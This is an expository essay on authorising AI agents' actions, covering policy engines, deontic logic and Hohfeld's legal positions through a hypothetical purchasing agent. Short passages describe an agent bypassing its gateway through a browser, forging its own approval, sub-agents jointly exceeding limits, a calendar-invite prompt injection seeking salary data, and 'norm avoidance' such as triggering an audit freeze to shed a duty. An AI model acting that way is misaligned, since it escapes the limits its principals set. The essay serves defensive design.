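# Formal theories of institutional authority and the design of permissions for AI agents

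## What do permission systems for AI agents decide?

Permission systems for AI agents mostly decide only whether a proposed action may go ahead. Companies now give agents work such as purchasing and refunds, so software engineers have to specify in code what those agents may do. Institutional authority is broader. It is the standing that an organisation's rules give a person to act in its name, or to change what others in it may and must do. A manager who decides which clerks may sign for deliveries has more of it than a clerk who may only sign. Deontic logic (the logic of permission and obligation), legal philosophy, economics, the law of agency and a branch of computer science each have a theory of how such authority works.

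An agent here is a program in which a large language model uses other software to work towards a goal over several steps. The model only produces output. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the developer supplies a list of tools, each with a description of the inputs it accepts. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request, known as a tool call, containing the tool's name and arguments. Ordinary code reads the request, runs the operation (a database query, say, or a payment) and returns the result to the model, which may then make another call.

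A policy engine is software outside the model that checks a proposed action against written rules and returns a decision before the action runs. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, made one generally available in March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway intercepts the traffic between agent and tools and evaluates each request before allowing or denying it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) says that the model proposes actions and the surrounding system decides whether to allow them. A prompt that tells the model not to overspend may make bad proposals rarer, but it leaves the decision with the model, which is the component that needs restraint.

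Where the engine runs affects which operations it can stop and how much information it has. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished before the developer's application receives any record of it, so a check inside that application comes too late. Surapani and colleagues find that a check close to the model has the most information about the task but is easier to bypass, while a check close to the protected resource is harder to bypass but often receives little more than a credential. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a human always be able to deny a call.

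### Lists, roles, attributes and default denial

The rules in a policy engine come from decades of work on access control. An access list specifies, for each resource, the identities that may use it. Role-based access control attaches privileges to a job, such as "buyer", and assigns people to that job. David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised it in 1992, and by 2010 it covered most users in enterprises of 500 or more, according to *Role Based Access Control RBAC*, a project page of NIST, the US standards institute. Attribute-based access control bases decisions on facts about the requester, the resource and the circumstances, such as the time of day. In NIST's *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*, Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) treat lists and roles as special cases in which the only attribute used is identity or role. Under default denial, the system refuses any request that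 no rule permits.

All of these rest on the principle of least privilege, which is that an actor should hold only the authority its task requires. Sharma and Grossman (2026) observe in *AC4A* that an agent tends to get access to all of an application or none of it, so users must trust it with more than the task needs. For a purchasing agent, least privilege would apply at several levels that Surapani and colleagues distinguish: which tools the model is shown, whether the current step needs the order tool at all, which supplier and amount the call contains, how much of the supplier's reply goes back to the model, and what a helper agent receives.

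### Two orders through the check

A hypothetical company's AI purchasing agent may place orders of up to 5,000 euros and needs a finance officer's approval for anything larger. It must record every order in the company's ledger within a day, and it may delegate part of its work to a second agent, called a sub-agent.

The company writes the spending limit in Cedar, the open-source policy language that AWS's engine uses. The rule permits the action "place order" when the requester is the purchasing agent and the amount is at most 5,000. AWS's *Policy Overview* contains a similar real rule, which lets a user named "refund-agent" issue refunds below $500.

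An employee now asks for office chairs. The agent finds a supplier and calls the order tool with an amount of 3,000 euros. The gateway turns this call into an authorization request with four parts: the requester's identity, taken from a login token; the action, taken from the tool's name; the resource, which is the gateway itself; and the context, which holds the call's arguments, including the amount. The engine compares the request with all its policies. One permit matches and no prohibition does, so the engine returns "allow" and the gateway forwards the order.

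The next request is for a machine that costs 8,000 euros. The engine evaluates it in the same way, but the amount fails the condition, so no permit matches and the engine denies the request by default. The company's rules don't forbid this purchase outright. It lacks an approval, yet the engine returns the same "deny" as it would for a purchase that nobody could authorise.

(Cedar's documentation calls the requester the "principal". In law and economics the principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, in this case the company, and the word has that meaning from here on.)

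To let the larger order through, the company could add a second rule that permits orders above 5,000 euros when the request contains an approval. But if the approval is an argument of the tool call, the model writes it, and the check relies on a claim made by the agent being checked. Surapani and colleagues raise this objection to attribute-based control of agents in general. In a sounder design, the officer logs in to a separate system to approve the order, and the gateway reads the approval there.

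Even a plain spending limit can be implemented wrongly. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states that refunds must be "limited to $500 or less", but its code tests for an amount below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails. This error only blocks legitimate work, whereas an error that allows too much is dangerous. Zhou and Zhang's November 2026 survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, gives an example in which a user permits an agent to send one summary to one recipient. The policy records both limits correctly, but the system then issues a credential that reads only "may send mail". The mail service rightly accepts the credential as valid and cannot recover the missing limits. Zhou and Zhang propose that the running controls let through only effects that the approved policy allows.

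### Ability, permission, obligation and power

Without the company's gateway, the agent could order for 8,000 euros or 80,000, because the supplier's system accepts its credential for any sum. Ability is what an actor can in fact do with its tools and credentials, while permission concerns which actions the company's norms allow. Zhou and Zhang likewise distinguish the availability of a tool from the authorization to use it. An agent can have either without the other. It may be permitted to order chairs for 3,000 euros, for example, but unable to because the supplier's site is down. A gateway removes ability where permission is missing, so the difference is easy to overlook as long as every route to the supplier runs through it. An agent with a web browser could bypass the gateway by using the order form on the supplier's site.

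The ledger entry is an obligation, an action that the agent must perform, in this case by a deadline. Permission to write in the ledger does not guarantee that the agent will make the entry. This kind of engine evaluates requests, so it has nothing to evaluate if the agent never sends one.

Institutional power, the least familiar of the four notions, is the capacity to change permissions, obligations or other institutional facts by a recognised act. The finance officer exercises it when she approves the 8,000-euro order, which the agent was not permitted to place until then. She has this power because the company's rules confer it, and she may have it even if she is not permitted to place orders herself. The agent can type "approved" into the same field in the same format, but doing so does not change what it is permitted to do. Zhou and Zhang use "grant" for delegating part of the user's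 authority to an agent under stated conditions, and "approval" for permitting a sensitive operation or widening the grant. Both acts are exercises of institutional power. Under their definition, an approval comes from the user or a "designated reviewer", and the organisation decides how reviewers are designated.

### What the check leaves open

The engine in the example can check that an approval exists, but not whether the officer had the standing to give it. She may have changed jobs last month, her own limit may be 7,000 euros, or a deputy may have signed for her. A programmer can add each of these facts as an attribute, but then somebody has the power to edit the attributes, and the same question arises about that person's standing. It also arises about whoever wrote the rules, since under AWS's account a policy's result depends only on the request and its context, not on who wrote the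 policy. Organisations seem to struggle even with the simpler task of tracing actions back to people. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, cited by Surapani and colleagues, only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

After the order goes out, the agent must record it in the company's ledger by the end of the day, but an answer of "allow" or "deny" cannot express that duty. It also cannot specify what should follow if the agent misses the deadline, such as a late record, a notice to the auditor or the agent's suspension. AWS listed the lack of date and time comparisons among its engine's limitations, so even the deadline would have to be handled outside the engine. However, XACML, an older policy language, has an element called "obligations", as NIST notes, and a few research systems, including AgenticRei,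 represent agents' duties as well as their permissions.

When rules conflict in Cedar, a matching prohibition always overrides a matching permit. Suppose the company forbids orders from a supplier with which it is in dispute, but the plant manager has authorised safety equipment from any supplier in an emergency. Cedar would still refuse an emergency order for safety equipment from that supplier. This is a sensible default for security, because a forgotten permit cannot undo a ban. But Cedar policies do not refer to one another, so the engine cannot give priority to the later rule, the more specific rule or the one from the higher office. Somebody has to foresee the emergency and write an exception into the ban. And if the company freezes the ledger for an audit, the ban on writing conflicts with the duty to record, but Cedar represents only the ban.

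Permission systems must also handle sub-agents. OpenFGA's *AI Agent Authorization*, the documentation of a relationship-based authorization system, distinguishes acting "on behalf of" someone from acting "as" them, and recommends that each agent have its own identity with bounded, revocable permissions. How tightly to bound them remains an open question. If the purchasing agent passes its limit of 5,000 euros per order to three sub-agents, each may spend that much on an order, and the individual checks don't add up the total. A separate literature addresses how to keep authority from growing along a chain of agents. Surapani and colleagues illustrate current practice with a travel booking in which a user caps a flight at $1,500 and a sub-agent charges $847. A payment service can check the amount, but they found no standardised mechanism for carrying the user's delegation in the token, or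 for withdrawing the payment authority if the user cancels halfway.

### Why agents are harder to authorise than fixed programs

A conventional purchasing program raises some of these questions too, but its developers fix the sequence of calls in advance, so an administrator can work out from the code which permissions it needs. An agent chooses its sequence of calls while it runs, based on natural language that mixes instructions with outside information. Zhou and Zhang derive three difficulties from this. They argue from constructed cases and do not measure how often each difficulty causes harm.

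The agent's plan is often incomplete when it receives its authority. Asked for chairs by Friday, it may discover only after some searching that the usual supplier is out of stock, and the alternatives may need different permissions. It could search the approved catalogue, or it could send the office floor plan to an outside furnishing service. Suppose both give an equally good result. An administrator who looks only at the second plan and trims its permissions to the minimum will still let the floor plan leave the company, because that plan cannot work otherwise. Least privilege therefore has to begin with the choice of plan. In Zhou and Zhang's notation, Π_q(g) is the set of plans that achieve goal g to at least quality q, A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires, and G is the set that the current grant supplies. The agent should look for a plan

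π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G,

and among the plans that qualify, weigh how much access each one needs against its cost and the user's effort. If it finds none, it can ask for a specific extension, settle for a lesser result or seek clarification. The scheme presupposes that someone can say when two results are equally good, and that exposures of different kinds are comparable. Zhou and Zhang concede that they often are not, and in that case would present the user with several plans and their trade-offs.

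A second difficulty is that information can rightly influence a decision without authorising anything. The agent has to read a supplier's quotation to learn the price. If the quotation also contains the sentence "finance has pre-approved orders up to 10,000 euros", the agent receives it in the same stream of text as the employee's request. Zhou and Zhang distinguish evidence that settles a choice within a grant of permission from an act that enlarges the grant. For example, a trusted directory may establish that Alice is the permitted recipient of a report, but a request in a retrieved document to send Bob a copy does not make him a permitted recipient. Restricting the format of the input does not help, since a bare "yes" to the question of whether a draft is approved for release can cause confidential data to be sent outside the organisation, even if the source of the "yes" has no authority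 to give it.

Surapani and colleagues describe how a check could respect this distinction. In their example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one calendar invitation contains a request to send salary data to an outside address. The agent proposes to read the personnel system and then send an email. The engine denies both calls because the task covers only reading the calendar and the motive for the calls came from an untrusted source. It does not need to recognise the invitation as an attack. A check at the mail service alone would find a valid token and an external recipient, and would have to either block all outside mail or let this message through. This defence would not stop a misleading quotation from steering the purchasing agent's 3,000-euro order to a bad supplier, because the order is within the agent's permissions and passes a check of amount and identity.

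Finally, effects can arrive late or overlap. The officer might approve the 8,000-euro order on Monday and withdraw her approval on Tuesday, while the order is still in a queue. In another case, the connection times out after the agent places an order, and the agent cannot tell whether the supplier received it. Revoking the agent's credential would prevent a retry, but it would not cancel the original order or show whether it went through. Zhou and Zhang describe a related case in which an agent with permission to buy one item passes the task to two purchasing sub-agents, each with permission to buy one. Each sub-agent stays within its own limit, but together they buy two items, one more than the original agent was allowed to buy.

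Database engineers have long had remedies for such problems. The system can reserve part of a shared limit before each purchase, in a single indivisible step, so that two agents cannot both claim the last item. It can also give each order an identifier that stays the same across retries, so that the supplier recognises a duplicate. The second remedy assumes that a retry repeats the original request. After a timeout, however, an agent may make a new plan, split the order in two or turn to another supplier, and the new request no longer carries the original identifier. Zhou and Zhang would have the system keep a record of the first order and treat the item as possibly bought until the supplier confirms what happened. This holds up legitimate purchases if the supplier never answers.

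## What can deontic logic say about what an agent may and must do?

Deontic logic studies what follows from statements about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Its notation needs only two symbols to express the purchasing agent's duty to record each order, which an answer of "allow" or "deny" cannot express. But unwanted conclusions also follow from those two symbols. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded the modern subject with a paper in 1951, and puzzles in which plausible axioms lead from sensible rules to absurd ones have driven much of the work since. A permission system that used those axioms would reach the same absurd conclusions.

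### The standard system

Standard deontic logic adds one operator to ordinary propositional logic. The formula Op means "it is obligatory that p", where p is a statement such as "the order is in the ledger within a day". With the usual signs ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), permission and prohibition are defined from obligation:

- Pp = ¬O¬p: p is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory.
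- Fp = O¬p: p is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives two axioms and a rule that are specific to obligation:

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If a conditional is obligatory and its condition is too, then so is its consequence.
- D: Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem of the logic, so is Op. Few logicians defend this rule on its merits, but it simplifies the mathematics.

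Deontic logic deliberately omits the formula Op → p (if p is obligatory, then p is true) because people and programs break rules. The corresponding formula for necessity holds, since whatever is necessary is true.

The usual interpretation uses possible worlds, or complete ways things could be. Each world has at least one "acceptable" alternative, in which everybody does what the norms of the original world require. Op is true if p holds in all the acceptable worlds, and Pp is true if p holds in at least one. The agent records its orders on time in every world acceptable to the company, so recording them on time is obligatory. It buys chairs in some of these worlds but not in others, so buying chairs is optional.

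In standard deontic logic, every act is obligatory, forbidden or optional, with no fourth category for acts that the rules do not mention. If no rule forbids an order for 8,000 euros, the order counts as permitted, whereas a permission engine that denies by default refuses it.

### Ross's paradox and free choice

In 1941 Alf Ross pointed out that a duty to mail a letter seems to entail a duty to mail it or burn it. For the purchasing agent, let r be "the agent records the order" and d "the agent deletes the order's paperwork":

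1. Or (the company's rule)
2. r → (r ∨ d) (a truth of logic)
3. O(r → (r ∨ d)) (from 2, by Necessitation)
4. O(r ∨ d) (from 1 and 3, by K)

The agent can satisfy line 4 by deleting the paperwork. Some logicians see no paradox, because line 1 still applies and the agent has violated it. Others say line 4 sounds odd only because nobody who knows that the agent must record the order would bother to state the weaker duty in conversation. Both defences assume that whoever reads line 4 can also see line 1. A monitoring program that stored each derived duty as a separate entry would mark line 4 as fulfilled once the agent deleted the paperwork. A sub-agent that received only line 4 could not tell which of the two options the company wanted.

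The corresponding puzzle about permission is more dangerous. "The agent may order from supplier A or supplier B" normally means that the agent can choose. In the standard system, though, P(a ∨ b) is true as long as one of the two orders occurs in some acceptable world, so neither Pa nor Pb follows, and the agent would hold a permission that it could not safely use with either supplier. The obvious remedy is a free-choice axiom, P(p ∨ q) → (Pp ∧ Pq). Let c be "the agent orders chairs" and t "the agent transfers the company's cash to an outside account":

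1. Pc (the company's rule)
2. P(c ∨ t) (from 1, because c implies c ∨ t)
3. Pt (from 2, by free choice)

If an agent may order chairs (c), then in standard deontic logic it may also do "c or t", where t is any other act. Under the free choice principle, permission to do "c or t" implies permission to do each, so permission to order chairs becomes permission to do anything. A system therefore has to give up either free choice or the step from c to "c or t". A policy engine like Cedar never takes that step, because it only compares a request with written conditions.

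### When the agent has missed the deadline

A contrary-to-duty obligation takes effect because somebody has violated another obligation. Rules about late records, penalties and notices to auditors are of this kind. Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that the standard system cannot represent them properly. Suppose the company has three rules about its ledger, and let n be "the agent sends the auditor a notice of late recording":

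1. The agent must record the order within a day: Or.
2. It ought to be that if the agent records the order on time, it sends no notice: O(r → ¬n).
3. If the agent does not record the order on time, it must send a notice: ¬r → On.
4. The agent does not record the order on time: ¬r.

These four sentences describe a routine situation in an accounts department. But lines 1 and 2 give O¬n by K, lines 3 and 4 give On, and axiom D rules out having both. Anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so after the first missed deadline a permission system could derive permission to place an 80,000-euro order, or a ban on all orders, and the rulebook would be useless.

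Dropping axiom D does not help much. The agent would still have a duty to send the notice and a duty not to send it, and these combine into O(n ∧ ¬n). Every proposition follows from a contradiction, so by the reasoning of Ross's paradox every proposition becomes obligatory.

Rewriting the conditionals doesn't solve the company's problem either. If it writes line 3 as O(¬r → n), line 3 follows from line 1, and so does O(¬r → q) for any q, including "if the agent misses the deadline, it deletes the ledger". If it instead writes line 2 as r → O¬n, line 2 follows from the fact that the agent was late. This second version is consistent, but it implies O(r ∧ n), a duty to record the order on time and also to report that it was late. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* discusses this consequence as the "pragmatic oddity". A planning program with that formula as its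 goal would have to send the auditor a false notice.

### Ranking the worlds

Most logicians now agree that a contrary-to-duty rule needs its own conditional operator. O(q | p) means that q ought to be the case given p. The semantics developed by Bengt Hansson and David Lewis ranks worlds from better to worse, and O(q | p) is true if q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. The company would rank prompt recording without a notice highest, late recording with a notice lower, and late recording without a notice lower still. The best worlds overall contain prompt records, and the best of the late worlds contain notices, so both duties are true without contradiction.

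Ranking also leaves room for exceptions. In an example from McNamara and Prakken's *Introduction* to a 1999 collection, you should pass someone the salt if they ask for it, but not if you also know it is poisoned. Both can hold because the best worlds in which someone asks need not include any with poisoned salt. Similarly, the agent can have a duty to record an order but no duty to record it while the ledger is frozen for an audit.

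The drawback is that the agent cannot always derive an actual duty from a conditional one. ¬r and O(n | ¬r) do not together imply On, because in the best worlds overall the agent was on time and sent nothing. Yet an agent that has just missed its deadline needs to know what to do next. A common compromise permits the inference once the condition is settled, meaning that it holds and nobody can change that. For the ledger, a clock is enough to determine this. If the agent has not recorded the order within a day, it can no longer do so on time, and the duty to send a notice takes effect.

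Tracking time does not help when the violation and the fallback duty concern the same act. In James Forrester's 1984 example, the rule is that if Smith kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently. A purchasing version might forbid orders from a supplier in dispute and add that any such order must be for the smallest possible quantity. If the software activates the quantity rule because it predicts that the agent will order from that supplier, it derives a duty to do what the company has forbidden, since placing a small order entails placing an order. The software should activate a fallback duty only once the violation is unavoidable, not when it is merely predicted.

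José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed a different solution, with separate operators for ideal and actual obligations. The agent's ideal obligation is to record the order and send no notice, but its actual obligation is to send one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear which kind of obligation is supposed to guide action, which is a serious gap for software that has to choose its next tool call.

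### Norms as pairs

Makinson and van der Torre (2007), in *What is Input/Output Logic?*, start from an older philosophical complaint. A rule can be obeyed or broken, but it cannot be true or false, and so it should not appear inside formulas as if it could. They write a norm as a pair (a, x), in which a is a condition and x is what the norm requires under that condition. In the simplest version, a set of norms G and a set of facts A produce the output

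out(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A))),

where Cn means "everything that follows logically from". The calculation has three steps: work out what follows from the facts, collect the requirements of all norms whose conditions are then met, and work out what follows from those requirements.

Let o be "the agent has placed an order". The company's rules become (o, r), (r, ¬n) and (¬r, n), and the facts are o and ¬r. The output contains n, which is useful, and r, which is no longer possible. A variant that feeds outputs back in as inputs would also produce ¬n, and therefore Chisholm's contradiction. To prevent this, Makinson and van der Torre look for the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts. Here the only such set leaves out (o, r), and the remaining output is that the agent must notify the auditor. The recording rule stays in the rulebook, so the violation can still be noted, but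 the rule is not used to work out what the agent should do now.

The results of this method depend on how the rules are written. If a single norm requires the agent to record the order within a day and attach the invoice, the method drops the whole norm once the agent is late, including the duty to attach the invoice. If the company had written two norms, the invoice duty would have survived. Makinson and van der Torre consider splitting all compound norms automatically, but remark that this "looks suspiciously like hacking". Policy writers can avoid the problem by putting one duty in each rule.

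### Rules with exceptions

A defeasible rule holds unless something overrides it. W. D. Ross drew a similar distinction in ethics between a prima facie duty, such as keeping a lunch appointment, and what a person must do all things considered, such as taking a choking child to hospital. Reasoning with defeasible rules is non-monotonic, meaning a new fact can remove a conclusion as well as add one. Cedar is a simple case, in which bans always override permits. A defeasible logic could also let the plant manager's emergency authorisation override the ban on a disputed supplier.

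Exceptions are useful because conflicts between duties are hard to contain. During the audit freeze, the agent has a duty to record an order and a duty not to write in the ledger. Checking that duties are consistent before joining them does not stop this conflict from creating unrelated duties. By Ross's step, the duty to record the order yields a duty to record it or pay some arbitrary invoice. That weaker duty is consistent with not writing in the ledger, so the two can be joined, and the result is a duty to pay the invoice. Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre (2023), in *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic*, therefore study systems that have a consistency check but omit Ross's step.

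Olszewski and colleagues also give a simple definition of an obligation with exceptions, under which something is obligatory if it follows from the norms that impose duties and there is no express permission to the contrary. The company could write a dispensation (a release from a duty in stated circumstances) as an express permission to leave orders unrecorded during a freeze.

An agent may, however, learn to bring about the exception. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls this "norm avoidance" and studies it in agents that learn from rewards. In some of the test settings, an agent can reach a state that defeats the norm blocking its goal. If the purchasing agent could request an audit freeze, it could release itself from its duty to keep records. The agent should not be able to change the facts that trigger an exception, for the same reason that the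 finance officer's approval should not be an argument that the model fills in.

### Is silence a permission?

An act is weakly permitted if no norm forbids it, and strongly permitted if the rules expressly grant it or it follows from something they grant. Standard deontic logic has only weak permission. A system requires only weak permission if it allows acts by default, and strong permission if it denies them by default.

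The distinction between weak and strong permission separates two orders that Cedar refuses. The 8,000-euro order is weakly but not strongly permitted, so a new grant is enough to let it through. An order from the disputed supplier is permitted in neither sense, so somebody has to lift or override the ban.

The consequences of an express grant are less obvious. Makinson and van der Torre distinguish two accounts of them, one of which is "forward" permission. On this account, one temporarily treats a single grant as a duty and adds it to the real duties, and whatever follows is permitted. Grants can be used only one at a time. If the agent may order a printer from supplier A and may order one from supplier B, it does not follow that it may order both. A gateway that checks each call separately cannot enforce this restriction.

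"Backward" permission concerns future rules. An act is protected if forbidding it would force the company to forbid something it has expressly permitted. For example, if no order may go out without a purchase number, a ban on issuing purchase numbers would forbid every order, including those the agent is expressly permitted to place. Forward permission matters to someone about to act and backward permission to someone making rules, so a permission system should run the forward test in the gateway and the backward test in the editor where administrators change the rules. The editor can then warn them before they save a ban that would cancel an existing grant.

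### Tying a norm to an actor

The statement "It is obligatory that the order is in the ledger" does not specify whose job it is to put it there. "Seeing to it that" (STIT) logics add an operator for agency. *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning* (van Berkel, 2023) traces them to work by Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff in 1988. In these logics, time branches into several possible futures, and each choice by an agent rules some of them out. An agent sees to it that p if p holds in every future that its choice leaves open.

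Deontic logic distinguishes an obligation not to bring something about from an obligation to prevent it. Let Ep mean "the purchasing agent sees to it that p", where p is "the supplier receives the company's bank details". O¬Ep requires the agent not to send the details, while OE¬p requires it to make sure that nobody does, including its sub-agents. A rule that blocks the agent's own calls can enforce O¬Ep, but OE¬p also requires supervision.

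John Horty used this framework to argue that what ought to happen can differ from what an agent ought to do. Suppose a person with five dollars can keep the money or gamble it, and gambling may win five more or lose everything. In the best possible world the person gambles and wins, so on the standard reading it is obligatory that the person gambles. Yet most people would say the person has no duty to gamble. By the same reasoning, a purchasing agent would have a duty to prepay an unknown supplier because the bargain might be genuine. Horty instead evaluates each choice by all its possible outcomes, not only the best one. Critics reply that similar puzzles arise where no agent is involved, so agency may not be the source of the problem.

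When several agents act at once, one agent's choice may not determine the result. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (Shi, 2024) distinguishes an action that ensures an outcome, whatever others do, from one that only leaves the outcome possible. Shi's example is two factories discharging a pollutant into the same river. With the numbers multiplied by a hundred, it also fits two purchasing agents that share a daily budget of 10,000 euros. One agent can spend up to 6,000 euros. The company tells the other that it may spend any amount as long as the total stays within the budget.

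| Permission | Meaning | In the budget example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, to ensure | Every amount that guarantees the budget is permitted | The agent may spend up to 4,000 |
| Strong, to admit | Every amount that could still fit the budget is permitted | The agent may spend up to 10,000 |
| Weak, to ensure | Some permitted amount guarantees the budget | A contract requires at least 3,000; spending 3,500 is safe |
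| Weak, to admit | Some permitted amount could still fit the budget | A contract requires at least 5,000; the other agent must hold back |

"Strong" here means that every action of a certain kind is permitted, whether or not anyone expressly granted it. The company's sentence can be read in either of the two strong senses. If both agents follow the more permissive reading, they can overspend together even though each obeys its instructions.

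Shi proves that none of the four notions can be defined from the other three, so a language with only one kind of permission cannot express the rest. He also gives a method for checking such permissions. Its running time is proportional to the size of the formula multiplied by the size of the model. But the model has to list every state and every available action, which is feasible for amounts in a budget but hardly for an agent that can write any email, unless somebody first sorts its possible actions into a manageable number of types.

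### Deriving duties from a list of permissions

Under default denial, administrators mostly write permissions. *From Explicit Allowances to Defeasible Deontic Operators* (Ciabattoni, Dik and colleagues, 2025) derives further permissions, prohibitions and obligations from such a list. In its system, one possible state is at least as good as another if it satisfies every listed permission that the other satisfies. An act is implicitly permitted in given circumstances if it occurs in at least one of the best states with those circumstances. It is defeasibly forbidden if the list yields a permission not to do it but no permission to do it, and defeasibly obligatory if omitting it is defeasibly forbidden.

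In the main example, one rule permits a robot to cross a junction on green, and another permits it to cross on green or flashing orange if no vehicle is coming from the right. From these rules, the logic derives permission to cross on green, and also when the light is not red and nothing is coming from the right. It does not derive permission to cross on red, or on flashing orange alone.

The system handles several of the older puzzles. Ross's step still works for implicit permissions but not for explicit ones, because an explicit permission covers only the wording on the list. Fallback duties cause no contradiction. Another test uses the rule that you should not eat with your fingers and the exception that you should when eating asparagus. In some earlier systems based on rankings, it follows that eating asparagus is forbidden. For the company, the parallel conclusion would be that emergencies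 are forbidden, because they call for an order from a banned supplier. Ciabattoni and colleagues avoid that result and keep both the general rule and the exception.

If the list of permissions contains only p, and p is possible, then p is defeasibly obligatory. A company that wrote only "the agent may order chairs" would therefore give its agent a duty to order chairs, unless it added that the agent may also refrain. This makes sense for a machine that may do only what somebody has permitted, since refraining is not on the list either, but people rarely write permissions that way. Anyone who used the system for purchasing would have to add the option of doing nothing to almost every permission.

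Reasoning in this system can also be slow. Deciding whether a formula is valid is PSPACE-complete, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. That may be tolerable when an administrator checks a new set of rules overnight, but it is a poor fit for a gateway that has to answer during a payment.

### What a policy language can use

Most of what deontic logic offers a policy language is modest and does not require a theorem prover. A policy language can return different answers for "forbidden" and "not granted". It can store a duty with its condition and a fallback for when the agent fails, keep each duty in a separate rule, and specify whether an agent must refrain from something or prevent it. It should not derive "A or B" from A. Current engines lack much of this. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, the 2026 paper on AgenticRei, notes that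 the policy languages Cedar and Rego have no construct for obligations. It proposes attaching a duty directly to a permission, so that an agent that may install software must also notify the head of security.

A company does not need to know whether norms have truth values, whether logical truths are obligatory, or which axioms exactly characterise a given ranking of worlds. Permissions to permit do matter to it, although they may seem just as academic. Input/output logic has no obvious way to express one norm inside another, and Ciabattoni and colleagues leave such higher-order permissions to future work. A finance officer who approves an order uses institutional power, and none of the systems described here explains how her approval changes what the agent may do.

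The more violations a company can make impossible, the less deontic logic it needs. According to McNamara and Prakken, Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot argued in 1993 that computer scientists must take deontic logic seriously whenever a system has to reason about the difference between what ought to be the case and what is. A spending limit that the gateway can enforce requires only a comparison of numbers. But the agent can fail to write in the ledger, so the company has to decide in advance what should happen if it does.

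## What does Hohfeld's analysis of legal rights add?

Hohfeld's analysis adds a second party to every permission and duty, and separate terms for changing them. Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld, an American jurist, published it in two papers in 1913 and 1917. He complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things. A supplier's right to payment means that a customer owes it money. The customer's right to choose its suppliers means only that it has no duty to anyone to choose differently. A right to cancel a contract lets its holder change what both sides owe.

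### The eight positions

Hohfeld replaced "right" with four terms and gave each a counterpart on the other side of the relation.

| Position | What it means for the holder | Correlative (the other party's position) | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The other party must do something for the holder | Duty | No-claim |
| Duty | The holder must do something for the other party | Claim | Privilege |
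| Privilege | The holder has no duty to the other party to refrain | No-claim | Duty |
| No-claim | The holder cannot demand the act from the other party | Privilege | Claim |
| Power | The holder can change the other party's positions | Liability | Disability |
| Liability | The other party can change the holder's positions | Power | Immunity |
| Immunity | The other party cannot change the holder's positions | Disability | Liability |
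| Disability | The holder cannot change the other party's positions | Immunity | Power |

Correlatives describe one relation from its two ends, so neither exists without the other. Opposites exclude each other. Towards a given person, for example, somebody has either a power to make a certain change or a disability. If the purchasing agent counts, for the moment, as a party that can hold such positions, all eight occur in the company's dealings:

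| Pair | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and duty | The supplier has a claim to payment for the chairs it delivered | The company has a duty to pay |
| Privilege and no-claim | The agent has a privilege of ordering chairs for 3,000 euros | The company has no claim that the agent refrain |
| Power and liability | The finance officer has the power to permit the 8,000-euro order | The agent has a liability, since she can change its permissions |
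| Immunity and disability | The company has an immunity against changes to its spending limit by the agent | The agent has a disability, since it cannot raise the limit |

"Liability" here means exposure to a change, which may be welcome, rather than owing damages. For example, the agent can buy the machine only because the officer can change its permissions.

Sergot, in *Normative Positions*, gives a semi-formal version of the first four positions, adapted from the Swedish legal theorist Lars Lindahl. In each formula the first letter stands for the holder, the second for the counterparty and F for an action:

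- Claim(x, y, F) ↔ Duty(y, x, F): x has a claim that y do F exactly when y has a duty to x to do F.
- Privilege(x, y, F) ↔ ¬Duty(x, y, not-F): x has a privilege of doing F exactly when x has no duty to y to refrain.
- No-claim(x, y, F) ↔ ¬Claim(x, y, F): x has a no-claim exactly when x has no claim that y do F.
- No-claim(x, y, F) ↔ Privilege(y, x, not-F): x has a no-claim exactly when y is free, as regards x, not to do F.

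A privilege to do something means only that the holder has no duty to refrain from it. The agent has both a duty and a privilege to record its orders, but it has no privilege to leave them unrecorded.

### Permitted as regards whom?

*Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It*, a 2026 paper, describes a privilege as a directed version of weak permission. Hohfeld's example was a man who owns a salad and promises one acquaintance never to eat it. He no longer has the privilege of eating it as regards that acquaintance, but he still has it as regards everybody else. Similarly, if the company has promised supplier A to buy all its office chairs from A for a year, an order to supplier B would breach a duty to A and to nobody else. A policy engine that returns "deny" does not show to whom the duty is owed. A record that names the counterparty would show that A's consent is enough to clear the order.

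A privilege does not protect its holder from interference. If the owners of a salad tell a guest to eat it if he can, he has the privilege of eating it, but they have not promised to let go of the dish. Similarly, an agent's permission to order chairs does not oblige the IT department to keep the ordering tool running, or a second agent to leave money in a shared budget. If the company wants either, it has to impose a separate duty on the department or the other agent. Markovich (2019), in *Understanding Hohfeld and Formalizing Legal Rights*, analyses freedom of speech as a claim against everyone else that they not stop the speaker.

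### From acting to changing who may act

In Hohfeld's account, a person has a legal power when a change in legal relations depends on facts that person controls. For example, someone who receives an offer to buy land for $10,000 can bind both sides by posting an acceptance. Until then, the recipient holds a power and the seller has a liability. Hohfeld reckoned that if the land is worth $15,000, the power is worth about $5,000.

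Hohfeld's definition of a power helps to find powers that nobody meant to grant. An agent that can escape its recording duty by requesting an audit freeze has a power over that duty, even if its permission list mentions only audit requests.

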